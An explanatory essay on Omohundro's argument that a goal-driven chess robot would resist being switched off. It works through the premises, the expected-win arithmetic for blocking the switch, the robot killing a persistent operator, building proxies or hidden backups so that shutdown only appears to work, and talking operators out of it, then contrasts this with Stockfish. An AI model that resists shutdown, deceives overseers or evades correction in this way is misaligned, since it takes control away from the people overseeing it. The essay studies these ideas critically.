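# The chess-playing robot that resists being switched off: Omohundro's self-protection argument and the shutdown problem

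## Background: goals, utility and the off switch before 2007

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that a robot built only to play chess will resist attempts to turn it off unless its designers take special precautions. The robot can't play chess while it is off, so if it chooses the actions that best serve its chess playing, it has a reason to stay on, even if nobody programmed it to care about its own survival.

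The chess robot is an example of what people now call instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that agents with quite different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals. Omohundro took the argument's vocabulary from economics. A newcomer needs to know about half a dozen of the terms, most of which sound ordinary but have technical meanings.

### Agents and expected utility

An agent is a system that chooses actions based on what it expects them to cause, whatever the system is made of. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk he gave in March 2008, Omohundro (2009) said he did not care whether an intelligent system ran on neural nets, theorem provers or genetic algorithms, as long as it took the actions most likely to accomplish its goal.

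A woman driving to a wedding is an agent in this sense. She can take the freeway, which is fast but sometimes jams, or a slower, more dependable back road. To choose, she needs a ranking of the outcomes and some idea of how likely each one is on each road.

A utility function ranks the possible outcomes by giving each one a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. For example, arriving with time to spare might be worth 10 to her, arriving just as the ceremony starts 9, and missing it 0. The numbers need not measure pleasure or money. She gets the likelihoods from her world model, which is her internal representation of her surroundings. She believes that the freeway jams one Saturday in five, badly enough to make her miss the ceremony, and that the back road always gets her there just as it starts.

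The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

For the freeway this comes to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. For the back road it is 9, so she takes the back road. Suppose the radio then reports that the freeway is clear, and she lowers her estimate of a jam to one in twenty. The freeway's expected utility rises to 9.5, so she takes it. The change in her beliefs changes her choice even though her preferences stay the same.

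Omohundro emphasized this separation between preferences and beliefs. In a talk at the Foresight Vision Weekend in November 2007, he said that AI researchers had mostly worked on beliefs, which let a system predict and affect the world accurately, and that the pressing task was to decide what the preferences should be. On this view, a machine could have an excellent model of the world and a utility function that nobody would want it to act on. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) makes the case in full, and its abstract is on his website beside the transcript of the talk.

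An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only because it helps to achieve a final one. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) make the same distinction in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, but call final goals "terminal". Attending the wedding is a final goal for the driver, and having petrol in the tank is an instrumental one. Her utility function gives no value to petrol itself, but she stops to fill up because every plan that starts with an empty tank scores badly. If the couple called off the wedding, she would no longer care about the petrol.

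Someone who saw her only at the pump could not tell which sort of goal she was acting on. Marklund and colleagues study this problem in AI systems that learn what people want by watching their choices. They show that in some environments, a system that confuses the two sorts of goal even slightly will serve the person very badly. A machine's behavior can be ambiguous in the same way. If it avoids shutdown, it might value its own continuation, or it might value something else that requires it to be running.

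Omohundro used the word "drives" for tendencies that goal-seeking systems will show unless something explicitly counteracts them, and he counted self-protection among them. A driver's need for petrol is roughly similar. Almost every car journey requires it, so one can predict that drivers will seek it without knowing where they are going.

### The expected utility theorem

So far, maximizing expected utility is just one way an agent might go about choosing. The reason to expect it of machines in general comes from a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. They started from an agent's choices between gambles, without assuming any numbers, and laid down a few conditions on those choices:

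- The agent can compare any two gambles: it prefers one or is indifferent.
- Its preferences do not run in circles. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- If B lies between A and C in its ranking, some gamble that mixes A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- If it prefers A to B, it still does when someone mixes the same chance of the same third outcome into both.

The theorem shows that any agent that meets these conditions behaves as if it had a utility function and always preferred the gamble with the higher expected utility, even if nobody wrote such a function into it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern dealt with gambles whose odds are known, like bets on a roulette wheel. Leonard Savage, and later Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann, extended the result to gambles more like bets on a horse race, where each bettor has to form an opinion of the odds.

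At the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in September 2007, Omohundro conceded that it would be hard to show that an AI system which had evolved in some complicated way obeyed any particular set of axioms (*Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*). He thought it a stronger argument to show what a system would lose by disobeying them. So he recast the theorem in terms of "vulnerabilities", his term for ways a system can use up resources (space, time, matter, usable energy) with no benefit by its own standards.

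Omohundro's example was an agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. It sees each move as an improvement, but after three moves it is back where it started, having used fuel for no gain, and is ready to repeat the trip. Agents with inconsistent beliefs about probability have a similar weakness, because a bookmaker can offer them a set of bets that they will each accept but that together lose them money whatever the outcome. In Omohundro's version of the theorem, a system with no such vulnerabilities must behave as a rational economic agent, maximizing expected utility according to its own probability estimates.

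Humans have many vulnerabilities, as Omohundro acknowledged. He thought evolution removes only the ones that come up. He described a bird that mistook its reflection in his car's shiny bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours every day for a month, presumably because its ancestors had never encountered bumpers. But a self-improving system, meaning one that understands its own program and can rewrite it, could look for weaknesses before anyone exploited them, and it would have an incentive to remove any that were easy enough to fix. Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that self-improvement makes systems converge on the architecture that von Neumann's work describes. He expected economists' model of a rational agent to fit advanced machines well, although it fits people rather poorly.

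That last step is a prediction about what machines will do to themselves, and it is not part of the theorem. *AI prediction case study 5*, a later assessment on the forum LessWrong, identifies a key assumption of Omohundro's, that AIs will re-express their goals as a utility function. The theorem also requires that the agent can compare all possible outcomes. Omohundro thought this reasonable because a system may one day have to choose between any two of them.

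The theorem also doesn't specify what the utility function rewards. It could reward chess wins, profit or world peace (all Omohundro's examples), and none of the theorem's conditions concerns survival. Any conclusion about self-protection therefore requires additional facts about the world, chiefly that most goals go unmet when the agent pursuing them stops running.

### "We can always unplug it"

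Omohundro's claim conflicts with the common-sense view that people can always unplug a machine. He wrote in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) that roboticists often give this answer when nervous onlookers ask about safety. The answer is sound for a lathe or a kettle, which has no world model and so cannot represent the plug or the hand reaching for it. It is less reassuring for a machine that predicts what people around it will do and chooses its actions accordingly, because such a machine can foresee being unplugged.

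In *Can digital computers think?*, a talk the BBC broadcast on its Third Programme on 15 May 1951, Turing (1951) imagined machines that think more intelligently than people do. He said that even if humans could keep the machines subservient, for instance "by turning off the power at strategic moments", the species would feel greatly humbled. He was explaining why people dislike the idea of a thinking machine, and mentioned the power switch only in passing, to show that the humiliation would remain even if humans kept control. He compared the danger to the prospect of pigs or rats superseding us, but said it was much closer and would, if it came at all, almost certainly come within the next millennium. He did not ask whether a machine might have reasons of its own to keep the power on.

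Another passage of *Can Digital Computers Think?* is closer to Omohundro's argument. Turing was answering Ada Lovelace's remark that Babbage's Analytical Engine could do only what people knew how to order it to perform. He agreed that a machine does what its programmers order unless it has a mechanical fault. But he thought the programmers need not know what the consequences of their orders will be, just as a gardener need not understand germination to plant a seed. Omohundro's robot fits that description closely, since its designers order it to play chess and its resistance to shutdown follows from that order without their having thought of it. Turing also mentioned switching machines off in the same talk, but he did not connect it with this point about unforeseen consequences.

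The best-known machine that refuses to be disconnected is HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spaceship in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). HAL plays chess and beats the astronaut Frank Poole. When HAL reports a fault in the ship's antenna, apparently in error, Poole and his crewmate Dave Bowman shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting it, but HAL reads their lips. It kills Poole while he is outside the ship, cuts off life support to the crew members in hibernation, and refuses to let Bowman back in, telling him the mission is "too important" to let him put it at risk. Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock and disconnects HAL by removing its modules one at a time.

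HAL tells Bowman that it is resisting because it cannot complete its mission if the crew disconnects it, which is an instrumental reason. But the film leaves HAL's motives ambiguous. Abrams, a scholar at Bangor University who has written on the making of the character, quotes Kubrick's view that HAL is "a conscious being, capable of pain and pleasure", and such a being might resist out of fear. Arthur C. Clarke's novel offers a third explanation, in which HAL cannot reconcile its duty to relay information accurately with orders to hide the mission's purpose from Bowman and Poole, and reasons that it would not have to lie to a dead crew. Omohundro's argument requires neither feelings nor contradictory orders, so it would apply to a chess robot with no inner life and a perfectly consistent goal.

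Stories about computers that refuse to give up control were circulating in 1968. In an episode of *Star Trek* broadcast that March, the crew races to disable a computer that has taken over their ship. Omohundro's Summit talk suggests, however, that his chess robot owes more to economics than to HAL. He listed golems, Prometheus, Frankenstein, the Sorcerer's Apprentice and fire-spitting giant robots as popular images of artificial life, remarked that it was not a very promising prospect, and turned to von Neumann's economics for a theory of what to expect.

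### Omohundro and computer chess in 2007

Omohundro came to the subject from physics and programming. According to *Steve Omohundro*, a profile on the science essay website Edge, he took degrees in physics and mathematics at Stanford and a doctorate in physics at Berkeley. He then became a professor of computer science at the University of Illinois and helped found the Center for Complex Systems Research. He designed the programming languages StarLisp and Sather, wrote the 3D graphics for the software package Mathematica, and built systems that learned to read lips and control robots. His site, *Innovative Ideas for a Better World*, also lists research posts at the NEC Research Institute and the International Computer Science Institute.

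By 2007 he was running a company, Self-Aware Systems, that was trying to build the kind of self-improving AI he warned about. He also sat on the advisory board of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an organisation concerned with the social consequences of AI, which had put on the Summit for an audience of about a thousand.

Chess was a natural choice of harmless-sounding task, and machines already excelled at it. IBM's Deep Blue had lost a match to Garry Kasparov in 1996 and won the rematch in 1997. Deep Blue combined brute-force search with a rule called minimax. It searched a vast number of possible continuations and scored the position at the end of each. It then played the move that led to the best score if the opponent always chose the reply that was worst for the program.

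In the terms used for the driver, the score serves as the utility function and the rules of chess as the world model. That model covers only the board, so a chess program of this kind cannot represent its own power cable or a person walking towards it. Omohundro's argument concerned what he called "sufficiently powerful" systems, with a chess player's goal and a far wider view of the world, rather than programs like this one.

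## The chess robot in Omohundro's talks and papers, 2007–2016

Omohundro used the chess robot for almost a decade, in talks, papers and finally a blog post. He kept its goal much the same but changed the story around it a good deal. In 2007 it was a program that surprised its programmer by trying to stay on. By 2013 it was a robot that would kill a roboticist who kept trying to unplug it. He claims more in the more violent versions than in the early ones, and he needs more assumptions to do so.

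### From chess program to chess robot

At the Singularity Summit on 9 September 2007, Omohundro suggested that a chess-playing program might have a utility function that scores each possible future by "the total number of games it wins in that future". Such a program would lose all its future wins if it were shut down, whereas one that counted only the game in progress would lose one win at most. Omohundro said that most agents give the lowest possible utility to a future in which they "die", and that such an agent would do "almost anything it can" to avoid one. The program in his example starts protecting itself from shutdown even though the programmer set out only to write a chess program and may not have foreseen this.

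Most of the defences that Omohundro described that day would protect a system from other machines, and no one in this version tries to switch it off. The system might keep copies of its utility function in safe places, or help to build social institutions that protect property. He also proposed "energy encryption", in which a weak system scrambles its store of usable energy so that no other system can unscramble it. A stronger system then gains nothing by seizing the energy and is better off trading.

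Eight weeks later, at the Foresight Vision Weekend on 4 November, Omohundro asked the audience to imagine a person trying to turn a chess machine off, and said the machine would do "everything in its power" to prevent it. His argument differed slightly from the earlier one. A rational agent uses energy, matter, space and time to bring about whatever it cares about. Losing these resources usually makes it less successful, so it will guard them. Shutdown is an extreme case, because a machine that is off can't use any of its resources. Omohundro therefore warned against building very powerful systems on the assumption that people can turn them off if they dislike the results.

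*The Basic AI Drives* appeared in February 2008 in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. Omohundro opened the paper with the chess machine, which he had used partway through his talks as an illustration. He asked whether building a chess-playing robot could do any harm, and answered that without special precautions the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines, copy itself and acquire resources regardless of anyone's safety. He attributed this to "the intrinsic nature of goal driven systems". The example now supported the paper's main thesis, that an AI system with a harmless goal may still be harmful. The machine had also become a robot, which makes its resistance easier to picture because a robot might physically get between a person and a plug.

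Omohundro presented the paper in a ten-minute talk at a workshop in Memphis on 3 March 2008. An earlier speaker, Ron Arkin, had ended a talk on the ethics of military robots by suggesting that some listeners might wish he were discussing chess machines. Omohundro replied that even chess robots could do harm, and that a carelessly built one would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

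The Memphis talk also describes a variant in which the robot might not play chess at all. A chess robot will probably have an internal register that records how many games it has won. If its designers tell it to make that number as large as possible, it can increase the number without playing, much as rats with wires in their pleasure centres pressed a lever and ignored food. Omohundro thought designers could avoid this by defining the utility function over what they want to happen in the world. The designers of the chess robot that resists shutdown have therefore already avoided a fairly basic mistake by asking for real wins, which the robot can't produce while it is off.

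### The argument step by step

None of these versions sets the argument out as a list of premises, but it can go like this:

1. The robot's utility is the number of games it wins from now on.
2. While the robot is off, it wins no games.
3. If it stays on, it expects to win some.
4. Its world model covers the off switch. It can foresee that somebody may switch it off, and it can predict how its own actions would change the chance of that.
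5. Some action open to it lowers the chance of shutdown and, after subtracting the wins the action costs, leaves the robot expecting more wins than any action that does not lower it.
6. The robot always takes the action with the highest expected utility.

Therefore the robot acts to lower the chance of shutdown.

Omohundro's audiences heard at least three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that the robot has a reason to avoid shutdown. Premises 1 to 3 are enough to support this, because they imply that, other things equal, a future in which the robot stays on scores higher than one in which it doesn't. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reads Omohundro as making this weakest claim, that a capable system with a specific goal may have a reason to stay active if that helps it complete the goal. This doesn't mean that every AI system will try to protect itself.

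The claim that the robot will act on its reason also requires premises 4 to 6. Each of them can fail even if the robot still has the reason. A program that models only the board fails premise 4. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) raises a more basic objection, that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the search space its designers defined. A robot bolted to a table with no network connection might satisfy premise 4 but fail premise 5, because it can see the hand approaching the switch but has no way to stop it. Premise 6 concerns how the machine makes decisions and rests on Omohundro's prediction that self-improving systems will turn themselves into maximizers of expected utility.

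Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, makes a similar distinction. He treats the human power to override an agent as a disadvantage that the agent would prefer to reduce. This preference is an incentive if some available action would reduce the disadvantage and leave the agent better off overall, and only what he calls a regret if no such action exists. He concedes that knowing an incentive's direction but not its size is not enough to predict behavior.

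The strongest claim is that the robot will do almost anything to stay on. It needs all six premises and two more:

7. Nothing else in the robot's utility function counts against the methods it might use.
8. The wins at stake outweigh the cost of nearly every method available.

Premise 7 is true of Omohundro's robot because he stipulated that its utility function counts only chess wins. Whether premise 8 is true depends on the circumstances, and it takes some arithmetic to see how strong an assumption it is.

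At the Summit Omohundro extended the argument beyond chess to "virtually any rational economic agent", which requires something like premises 2 and 3 to hold for most goals. The philosopher Gallow, whose work Clark discusses, doubts that they do. He considers an agent with randomly selected desires and concludes that we should give no better than even odds to her making choices that promote her own survival. This result does not affect the argument about the chess robot, because the robot's goal is not random and we can check that shutdown frustrates it. But it suggests that Omohundro could not extend the argument to nearly all rational agents just by pointing out that dead agents achieve nothing, since some goals are met equally well in a world without the agent.

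### A thousand wins

Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if nobody interferes, and believes there is a 50% chance that its operator will switch it off now, for good. If it allows this, its expected number of wins is

$$0.5 \times 1000 + 0.5 \times 0 = 500.$$

The robot could instead block the switch. Suppose that blocking is certain to work but takes time in which the robot would have won ten games. Its expected wins are then 1,000 − 10 = 990, so it blocks the switch. The robot attaches no value to staying on in itself. It gives up ten wins to protect many more, much as the driver in the earlier example stops for petrol to reach the wedding.

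More generally, let *W* be the wins it expects if left running, *p* the probability of shutdown if it does nothing, and *c* the cost of blocking, in wins. Allowing shutdown gives (1 − *p*)*W*, and blocking it for certain gives *W* − *c*. Blocking is better whenever

$$c < pW.$$

Here *pW* is 500, so the robot would give up as many as 499 wins to keep the operator away from the switch.

The robot will leave the switch alone if the chance of shutdown is small enough. At half a percent, the same formula gives 995 expected wins for doing nothing and 990 for blocking. The robot still has a reason to prefer staying on, but blocking would reduce its expected wins. Blocking can be worthwhile even if it is unreliable. If the risk is the original 50% and the attempt works only half the time, the chance of shutdown falls to 25%, and the robot expects 0.75 × 990 = 742.5 wins, compared with 500 if it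 does nothing.

The robot's response to a threat also depends heavily on how many games it expects to win. A robot that expects 1,000 wins will give up ten of them to remove any risk of shutdown above one in a hundred. If it expects a million wins, it will give up the same ten to remove any risk above one in a hundred thousand. Omohundro's utility function counts every game the robot will ever win, so his robot would react even to quite unlikely threats. A robot built to win only this afternoon's tournament might ignore them, and would have no reason to mind shutdown once the tournament was over. This is probably the best support for "almost anything", because when the robot expects a very large number of wins, most countermeasures sacrifice few by comparison.

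The arithmetic also doesn't support how Omohundro sometimes put the point. He told the Memphis audience that actions which allow the robot to be turned off have "very, very low utility". In the example, allowing shutdown has an expected utility of 500, half the best possible result. Being off scores zero, but so does a long future in which the robot loses every game. The robot's choice depends on the gap between its options, so the zero score for being off doesn't by itself mean that the robot will go to extremes.

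### What "drive" concedes

The 2008 abstract describes drives as tendencies that are present "unless explicitly counteracted". At the Summit, Omohundro said he chose the word because these tendencies resemble human drives. An agent whose top-level goals contradict a drive doesn't have to follow it, but ignoring it has "an economic cost". Hunger works roughly this way. A hunger striker can refuse food, but she needs a reason that outweighs her hunger, and she suffers for refusing.

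In the chess example, a robot that allows shutdown gives up 490 expected wins, the difference between 990 and 500. To counteract the drive, its designers would have to penalize resistance by more than that. If they subtracted 600 from the robot's utility whenever it blocked the switch, blocking would be worth 390, less than the 500 from allowing shutdown, so the robot would let the operator switch it off.

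The phrase means that resistance is the default but not inevitable, even for a perfectly rational machine. Designers who anticipate the problem might prevent it by giving the chess robot a different utility function. The word "explicitly" matters because the designers' good intentions won't help if they leave shutdown out of the robot's goals. The phrase also makes the claim harder to test, because whenever a capable machine shuts down quietly, somebody can say that something must have counteracted the drive. The claim has content only if we can identify the counteracting feature independently of the behavior it explains.

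At the Foresight weekend, Omohundro suggested that society could do some of the counteracting. He said that even agents with no moral sense will behave if society reliably punishes them by more than they hope to gain. A punishment would mean fewer wins for the chess robot, so the robot would weigh it when choosing what to do. Premise 5 might then fail, though premise 6 would still hold. But somebody would have to be able to catch and punish the robot. Omohundro thought ordinary humans would not be powerful enough, and that we would need other AI systems to do it.

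Omohundro was also sceptical of simple restraints. In Memphis he discussed stopping a system from improving itself by putting an operating-system barrier around its machine code, or by making it feel nauseous at the thought of changing its source code. He expected an intelligent system to treat either restraint as a problem to solve. It might build proxy agents to run the modified computations, or add a new layer of software over the old one and make its changes there. He thought it hopeless for designers to try to "whack all the moles".

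In the 2008 paper's section on self-protection, Omohundro raises the same worry about utility functions with built-in time limits, which are meant to leave a robot no reason to keep itself running after its goal expires. He argues that unless designers set such limits very carefully, the robot will have a motive to create or hire other agents that are free of them.

Whether this objection works depends on what the time limit applies to. Suppose the robot can win 100 games before Friday, but could give up ten of those wins to build a proxy that would win another 900 afterwards. If the designers have fitted a timer that stops the robot on Friday, but its utility function still counts later wins, building the proxy gives 990 wins and not building it gives 100, so the robot builds it. If the utility function itself stops counting wins on Friday, no matter who is playing, the proxy's 900 wins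 are worth nothing and building it would only lose the robot ten wins. So Omohundro is right that a careless time limit fails, but a more careful one seems to remove the motive for building proxies. *Stopping Superintelligence*, an essay written in reply to him, takes the more optimistic view that it is tractable to design a machine that switches itself off at a set time. Even with the more careful limit, the robot still has a reason to resist anyone who tries to switch it off before Friday.

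At the Summit he had raised a similar objection to goals that limit resource use. Designers can try them, he said, but the system will still be under pressure to get more resources if it can. This objection is weaker than the one about proxies, and it seems to assume that the limit is added to an otherwise unlimited goal. If the utility function assigns no value to further resources, it is not clear where the pressure would come from.

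### The robot becomes a killer

In the 2008 paper, the robot strenuously resists being switched off. By 2012, Omohundro had added a person who keeps trying to do so. His article for the Australian magazine *Issues*, posted on the site of his company, Self-Aware Systems, starts with the familiar reassurance that we can always unplug a robot. He wrote that the robot will block the attempt and, if you persist, will develop "a subgoal of trying to stop you permanently". He added that the robot would dislike a change of goals for much the same reason, since it would play less chess if you altered it to play checkers as well.

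In 2012 Omohundro also argued that the drives apply almost as strongly to agents that are less than fully rational. He gave the example of insects, which expertly avoid predators even though their actions are completely pre-programmed. This is a doubtful analogy for the chess robot. Natural selection gave insects their evasive behavior directly, by killing off the ones that lacked it. The chess robot is interesting because nothing has selected it for survival, and it has to work out for itself that staying on serves its goal.

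The most quoted version is in "Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good", which came out in the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* in April 2014. The wording is older than that, because *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* excerpts the preprint and dates from February 2013. The robot's utility function now rewards winning as many games as possible "against good players". Omohundro asks the reader to imagine being unplugged from the robot's point of view, and then reasons in three steps:

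- A future without chess has very low utility, so the robot forms the subgoal of preventing anyone from unplugging it.
- If it believes that the roboticist will persist, it has a motive to stop the roboticist permanently.
- Its utility function gives no negative weight to murder, so the robot "will become a killer".

The last step relies on premise 7, and its reasoning is sound but incomplete. If the utility function counts only chess wins, killing someone does not in itself lower the robot's utility. But a maximizer would kill only if that were its best option, and the argument doesn't show that it is.

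Suppose the robot would win 1,000 games if left alone, but the operator will try to switch it off once a week for forty weeks. If the robot has to give up ten wins to block each attempt, it loses 400 and is left with 600. If it could get rid of the operator for good by giving up 50, it would have 950. So Omohundro is right that persistence changes the calculation, since it makes a permanent solution worth the lost wins. If the robot could instead talk the operator out of it by giving up 20 wins, it would have 980 and would choose to do that. Killing the operator might also bring the police. If they had a 60% chance of disconnecting the robot before it could win another game, the killing would leave it with an expected 0.4 × 950 = 380 wins, fewer than if it blocked the switch every week.

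Omohundro has shown that this robot would kill if killing were the easiest reliable way to keep playing. That is disturbing, and it is a good reason not to build the robot. But predicting that it "will become a killer" requires facts about its alternatives that the example doesn't include.

The same post describes several quieter ways for a system to protect itself. It could harden its body, store its data redundantly with error detection, spread its information across several places, secure itself against intruders and learn to detect deception. It could also copy itself, which Omohundro observed would make the loss of any one copy less catastrophic. He thought each copy would still usually protect itself, because it would be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. His point about copies can be extended to a backup that starts only when the original stops. The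 off switch would then be almost harmless to the robot's goal, since the robot would lose only the games it missed during the changeover, and the operator could press it without meeting any resistance. This is arguably worse for the operator than a struggle over the plug, because the shutdown appears to have worked.

Omohundro also allowed that a system expecting destruction may accept a change to its goal, which it would usually resist, if the new goal preserves part of the old one. He imagined criminal systems agreeing to "rehabilitation", in which they add law-abiding terms to their utility functions to avoid incarceration. The chess robot could make a similar bargain. If it could not otherwise prevent its shutdown, it would do better to let its owner add checkers to its goal and go on to win 500 games of chess than to win none.

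### "Judgment Day" and the critics

The journal's publisher, Taylor & Francis, promoted the 2014 paper with a press release titled *Chess robots to cause Judgment Day?* on the newswire Cision. The release asks readers to consider what might happen the next time they beat a computer at chess, since the computer "could be a very sore loser". It quotes the unplugging passage correctly and compares the prospect to the plot of a *Terminator* film.

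The release's sore loser is almost the opposite of Omohundro's robot, which would gain nothing from revenge because revenge wins no games. Its utility function rewards wins against good players, so it has reason to preserve a human who can beat it. The person in danger is whoever tries to unplug it. The rest of the release is closer to the paper. It quotes Omohundro's claim that "most simple utility functions will cause harmful behaviour" and reports his proposal to develop a sequence of provably safe systems first and then apply them to all later autonomous systems.

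The journalist Patrick Tucker wrote about the paper in an article that the blog Hot Air reposted as *Why there will be a robot uprising* (2014). After quoting the unplugging passage, Tucker concludes that better logic makes a robot more likely to fight back with deadly force. He reads the claim that the robot has a reason to resist as a claim that it will do almost anything to resist. A more logical robot would be better at finding the easiest way to protect its wins, which might be to say something reassuring. Tucker's reading is understandable, though, given the paper's phrase "will become a killer." Some readers enjoyed the example. When BillWoodruff posted the article to a programmers' forum, someone replied "I can't let you win Dave," in the manner of HAL.

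On 18 January 2016, in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced the argument to a single sentence. He wrote that a chess player cannot play while switched off, so if your goal is to play good chess, "you should try to keep yourself from being turned off". He said that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble understanding this and explaining it to his friends. The sentence omits the utility function, the expected utility theorem, the roboticist and the murder, and it uses "should" where the 2008 paper uses "will". Taken literally, it means only that the robot has a reason to avoid shutdown, which is the easiest of the claims to defend.

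Omohundro seems to have written the post in some exasperation. He had expected people to agree that there was an issue and start working out how to design safe systems. Instead, he reported, audience members at some of his older lectures had stood up, red in the face, screaming that economics doesn't describe intelligence. Others told him he was anthropomorphizing, or that his view of intelligence was insufficiently "feminine". Some said the argument applied only to evolved systems, only to logic-based ones, or only to emotional ones. Some called autonomy a "myth". He also mentioned hundreds of vitriolic posts on discussion forums.

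This is Omohundro's own account of his opponents. He names none of them and gives each objection in a few words, so it is hard to know how good the full objections were.

Omohundro's main reply is that the drives apply to any system that is trying to accomplish something, including biological minds, committees, companies, insect hives and bacteria. This fairly answers those who wanted to confine the argument to evolved, logical or emotional systems, since the argument has no premise about evolution, logic or emotion. It also partly answers the charge of anthropomorphism, since one can work out that 990 is more than 500 without attributing feelings to the robot. But Omohundro is partly responsible for that charge, because he asked readers to take the robot's point of view and compared it to a paranoid sociopath.

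The objection about economics is harder to dismiss. Someone who denies that economics describes intelligence is denying premise 6. The one-sentence version avoids this dispute without answering it, because it no longer predicts what the robot will do. A nine-year-old can see that a chess player has a reason to stay on, but very smart people who also see this could disagree about whether real machines will reliably act on such reasons. The post has no specific reply to the remarks about femininity and the myth of autonomy.

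Omohundro acknowledged that the argument fails for what he called "perverse" goals, such as turning yourself off, but he thought these were irrelevant to most real systems. He did not think people should stop building autonomous systems. He had seen no evidence that it was extremely hard to give machines goals in line with human values, though he warned that simple proposals tend to create complicated incentives that lead back to the same behavior. He called for a rigorous science of goal-driven systems and thought a formal model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares was a great start.

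The chess machine reached mainstream computer science despite the hostility that Omohundro described. Clark points out that thirteen years after the 2008 paper, the field's standard textbook used a chess machine to make much the same argument. The textbook's machine hypnotizes or blackmails its opponent and takes over extra computing power, behavior the textbook calls "a logical consequence of defining winning as the sole objective".

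## Chess programs that do not resist, and what the argument assumes

Chess engines now play better than any human, but they don't resist being shut down, and anyone can do it by closing a window on a screen. Omohundro's argument might seem to predict some resistance from machines so good at winning games, especially since their programmers didn't take the special precautions he asked for. One reason engines don't resist is that their model of the world includes only the board, as the earlier sketch of Deep Blue suggested.

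### How Stockfish chooses a move

Stockfish is a free chess engine, meaning a program that takes in a position and returns a move, and it is among the strongest in the world. It works roughly like this:

1. It records the position: the piece on each square, whose turn it is, and a few facts that the rules require, such as whether each side may still castle.
2. It lists the legal moves. White has 20 at the start of a game.
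3. It makes each move on an internal copy of the board, lists the opponent's legal replies, and carries on in the same way. One move by each side already leads to 400 positions, so it can rarely follow every line to the end of the game.
4. Where it stops looking ahead, it estimates how good the position is for the player whose turn it is. Older versions added up points for things like extra pieces and a safe king. Newer ones use a small neural network that learned to make the estimate from a large number of example positions.
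5. It works back from these estimates to a move by minimax, the rule that Deep Blue used.

The last three steps fit into a short formula. Let *e*(*s*) be the estimate for position *s*, and let *s<sub>m</sub>* be the position after move *m*. The value of *s*, looking *d* moves ahead, is

$$V_d(s) = \max_{m}\,\bigl[-V_{d-1}(s_m)\bigr], \qquad V_0(s) = e(s).$$

The minus sign is needed because whatever is good for one player is equally bad for the other. Final positions have a fixed value for a win, a loss or a draw. The engine plays the move that gives the maximum.

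Programmers put much of their ingenuity into letting the engine skip moves. Suppose Stockfish has found that a knight move leaves it at least 0.3 of a pawn ahead, whatever the opponent does. It then tries a queen move and finds a reply that leaves it a full pawn behind. It can drop the queen move without looking at any other replies, because this one already makes the queen move worse than the knight move. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, lets the engine look much further ahead in the same time. It searches one move deep, then two, then three, until its time runs out.

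Stockfish's reliance on search shows in its mistakes. An essay titled *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives a position in which White has extra pieces that can't accomplish anything, while Black can move the king back and forth for the rest of the game. A human can see that this is a draw, but Stockfish scores it as a clear win for White until someone plays the moves out.

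### More computing power

A deeper search can correct that sort of mistake, because the missing information is further down the tree of moves. But no depth of search would let Stockfish account for being unplugged, because the function *e*(*s*) takes a chess position, which contains no information about the computer or its owner. The score is the same whether the owner plans to leave the machine running for a year or unplug it in ten seconds.

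Stockfish has a kind of off switch. The program that passes it the opponent's moves can also send it the command "stop", which makes it end its search and return the best move it has found so far, or "quit", which makes it close. Its programmers wrote a check for these commands into the code that runs the search. But the commands are not chess moves, so they don't appear in the search tree. Stockfish complies because no part of it compares a future in which somebody sends "quit" with one in which nobody does.

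With unlimited computing power, Stockfish could follow every line to checkmate or a draw, so its estimates would be exact and it would play perfect chess. Its output would still be one legal move. A post on the blog of CITP, a technology policy center at Princeton, includes a graph in which chess programs' performance rises in nearly a straight line over more than 30 years, although computing capacity grew exponentially. The post uses the graph to question whether machines that design better machines would set off an explosion of intelligence. The more basic point for the chess robot is that the extra computing power made the programs better at chess.

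A search program can still do damage by accident. If its programmer forgets to limit its memory use, the operating system may shut down other programs to make room. The program takes the memory without having calculated that doing so would win games, and it would take just as much if that lost them. This makes its behavior different from the resource-grabbing that Omohundro predicted, though an observer might confuse the two.

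### "Simply false"

Participants in a LessWrong thread, *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?*, argued over this gap between Omohundro's robot and real chess programs. One commenter called the argument "simply false" for chess programs. The commenter wrote, correctly in the case of Stockfish, that these programs play better than any human and have a simple goal, yet show none of the robot's behavior and would not "even if given infinite computing power".

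Omohundro's defenders conceded most of the objection. One called chess programs "kind of a misleading example", because such a program lacks the "cognitive scope" to do anything alarming. On this view, the difference between a chess program and a dangerous AI lies in the architecture, not the goal. The more flexible an AI is, and the more of the world it senses, the more likely it is to reach its goal in a way nobody intended. Another defender agreed that Omohundro "fluffs this point" in the opening of the 2008 paper, but thought the idea defensible if "sufficiently powerful" implies general intelligence.

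This seems to be what Omohundro had in mind. He had described a self-improving chess player that would start with the rules in formal logic, simulate games and study them for regularities, which is very different from running a fixed search procedure. His Memphis definition of an intelligent system also requires "taking actions in the world", which arguably rules out Stockfish.

General intelligence alone would not necessarily make a machine resist shutdown either. Somebody in the LessWrong thread asked why IBM's Watson, the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, would care about having its plug pulled if engineers gave it general intelligence and consciousness. It might not, because even a brilliant machine with no goal beyond answering the current question would have no reason to keep running afterward. The defenders' argument requires a machine that is generally intelligent and also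 has a goal that shutdown would frustrate.

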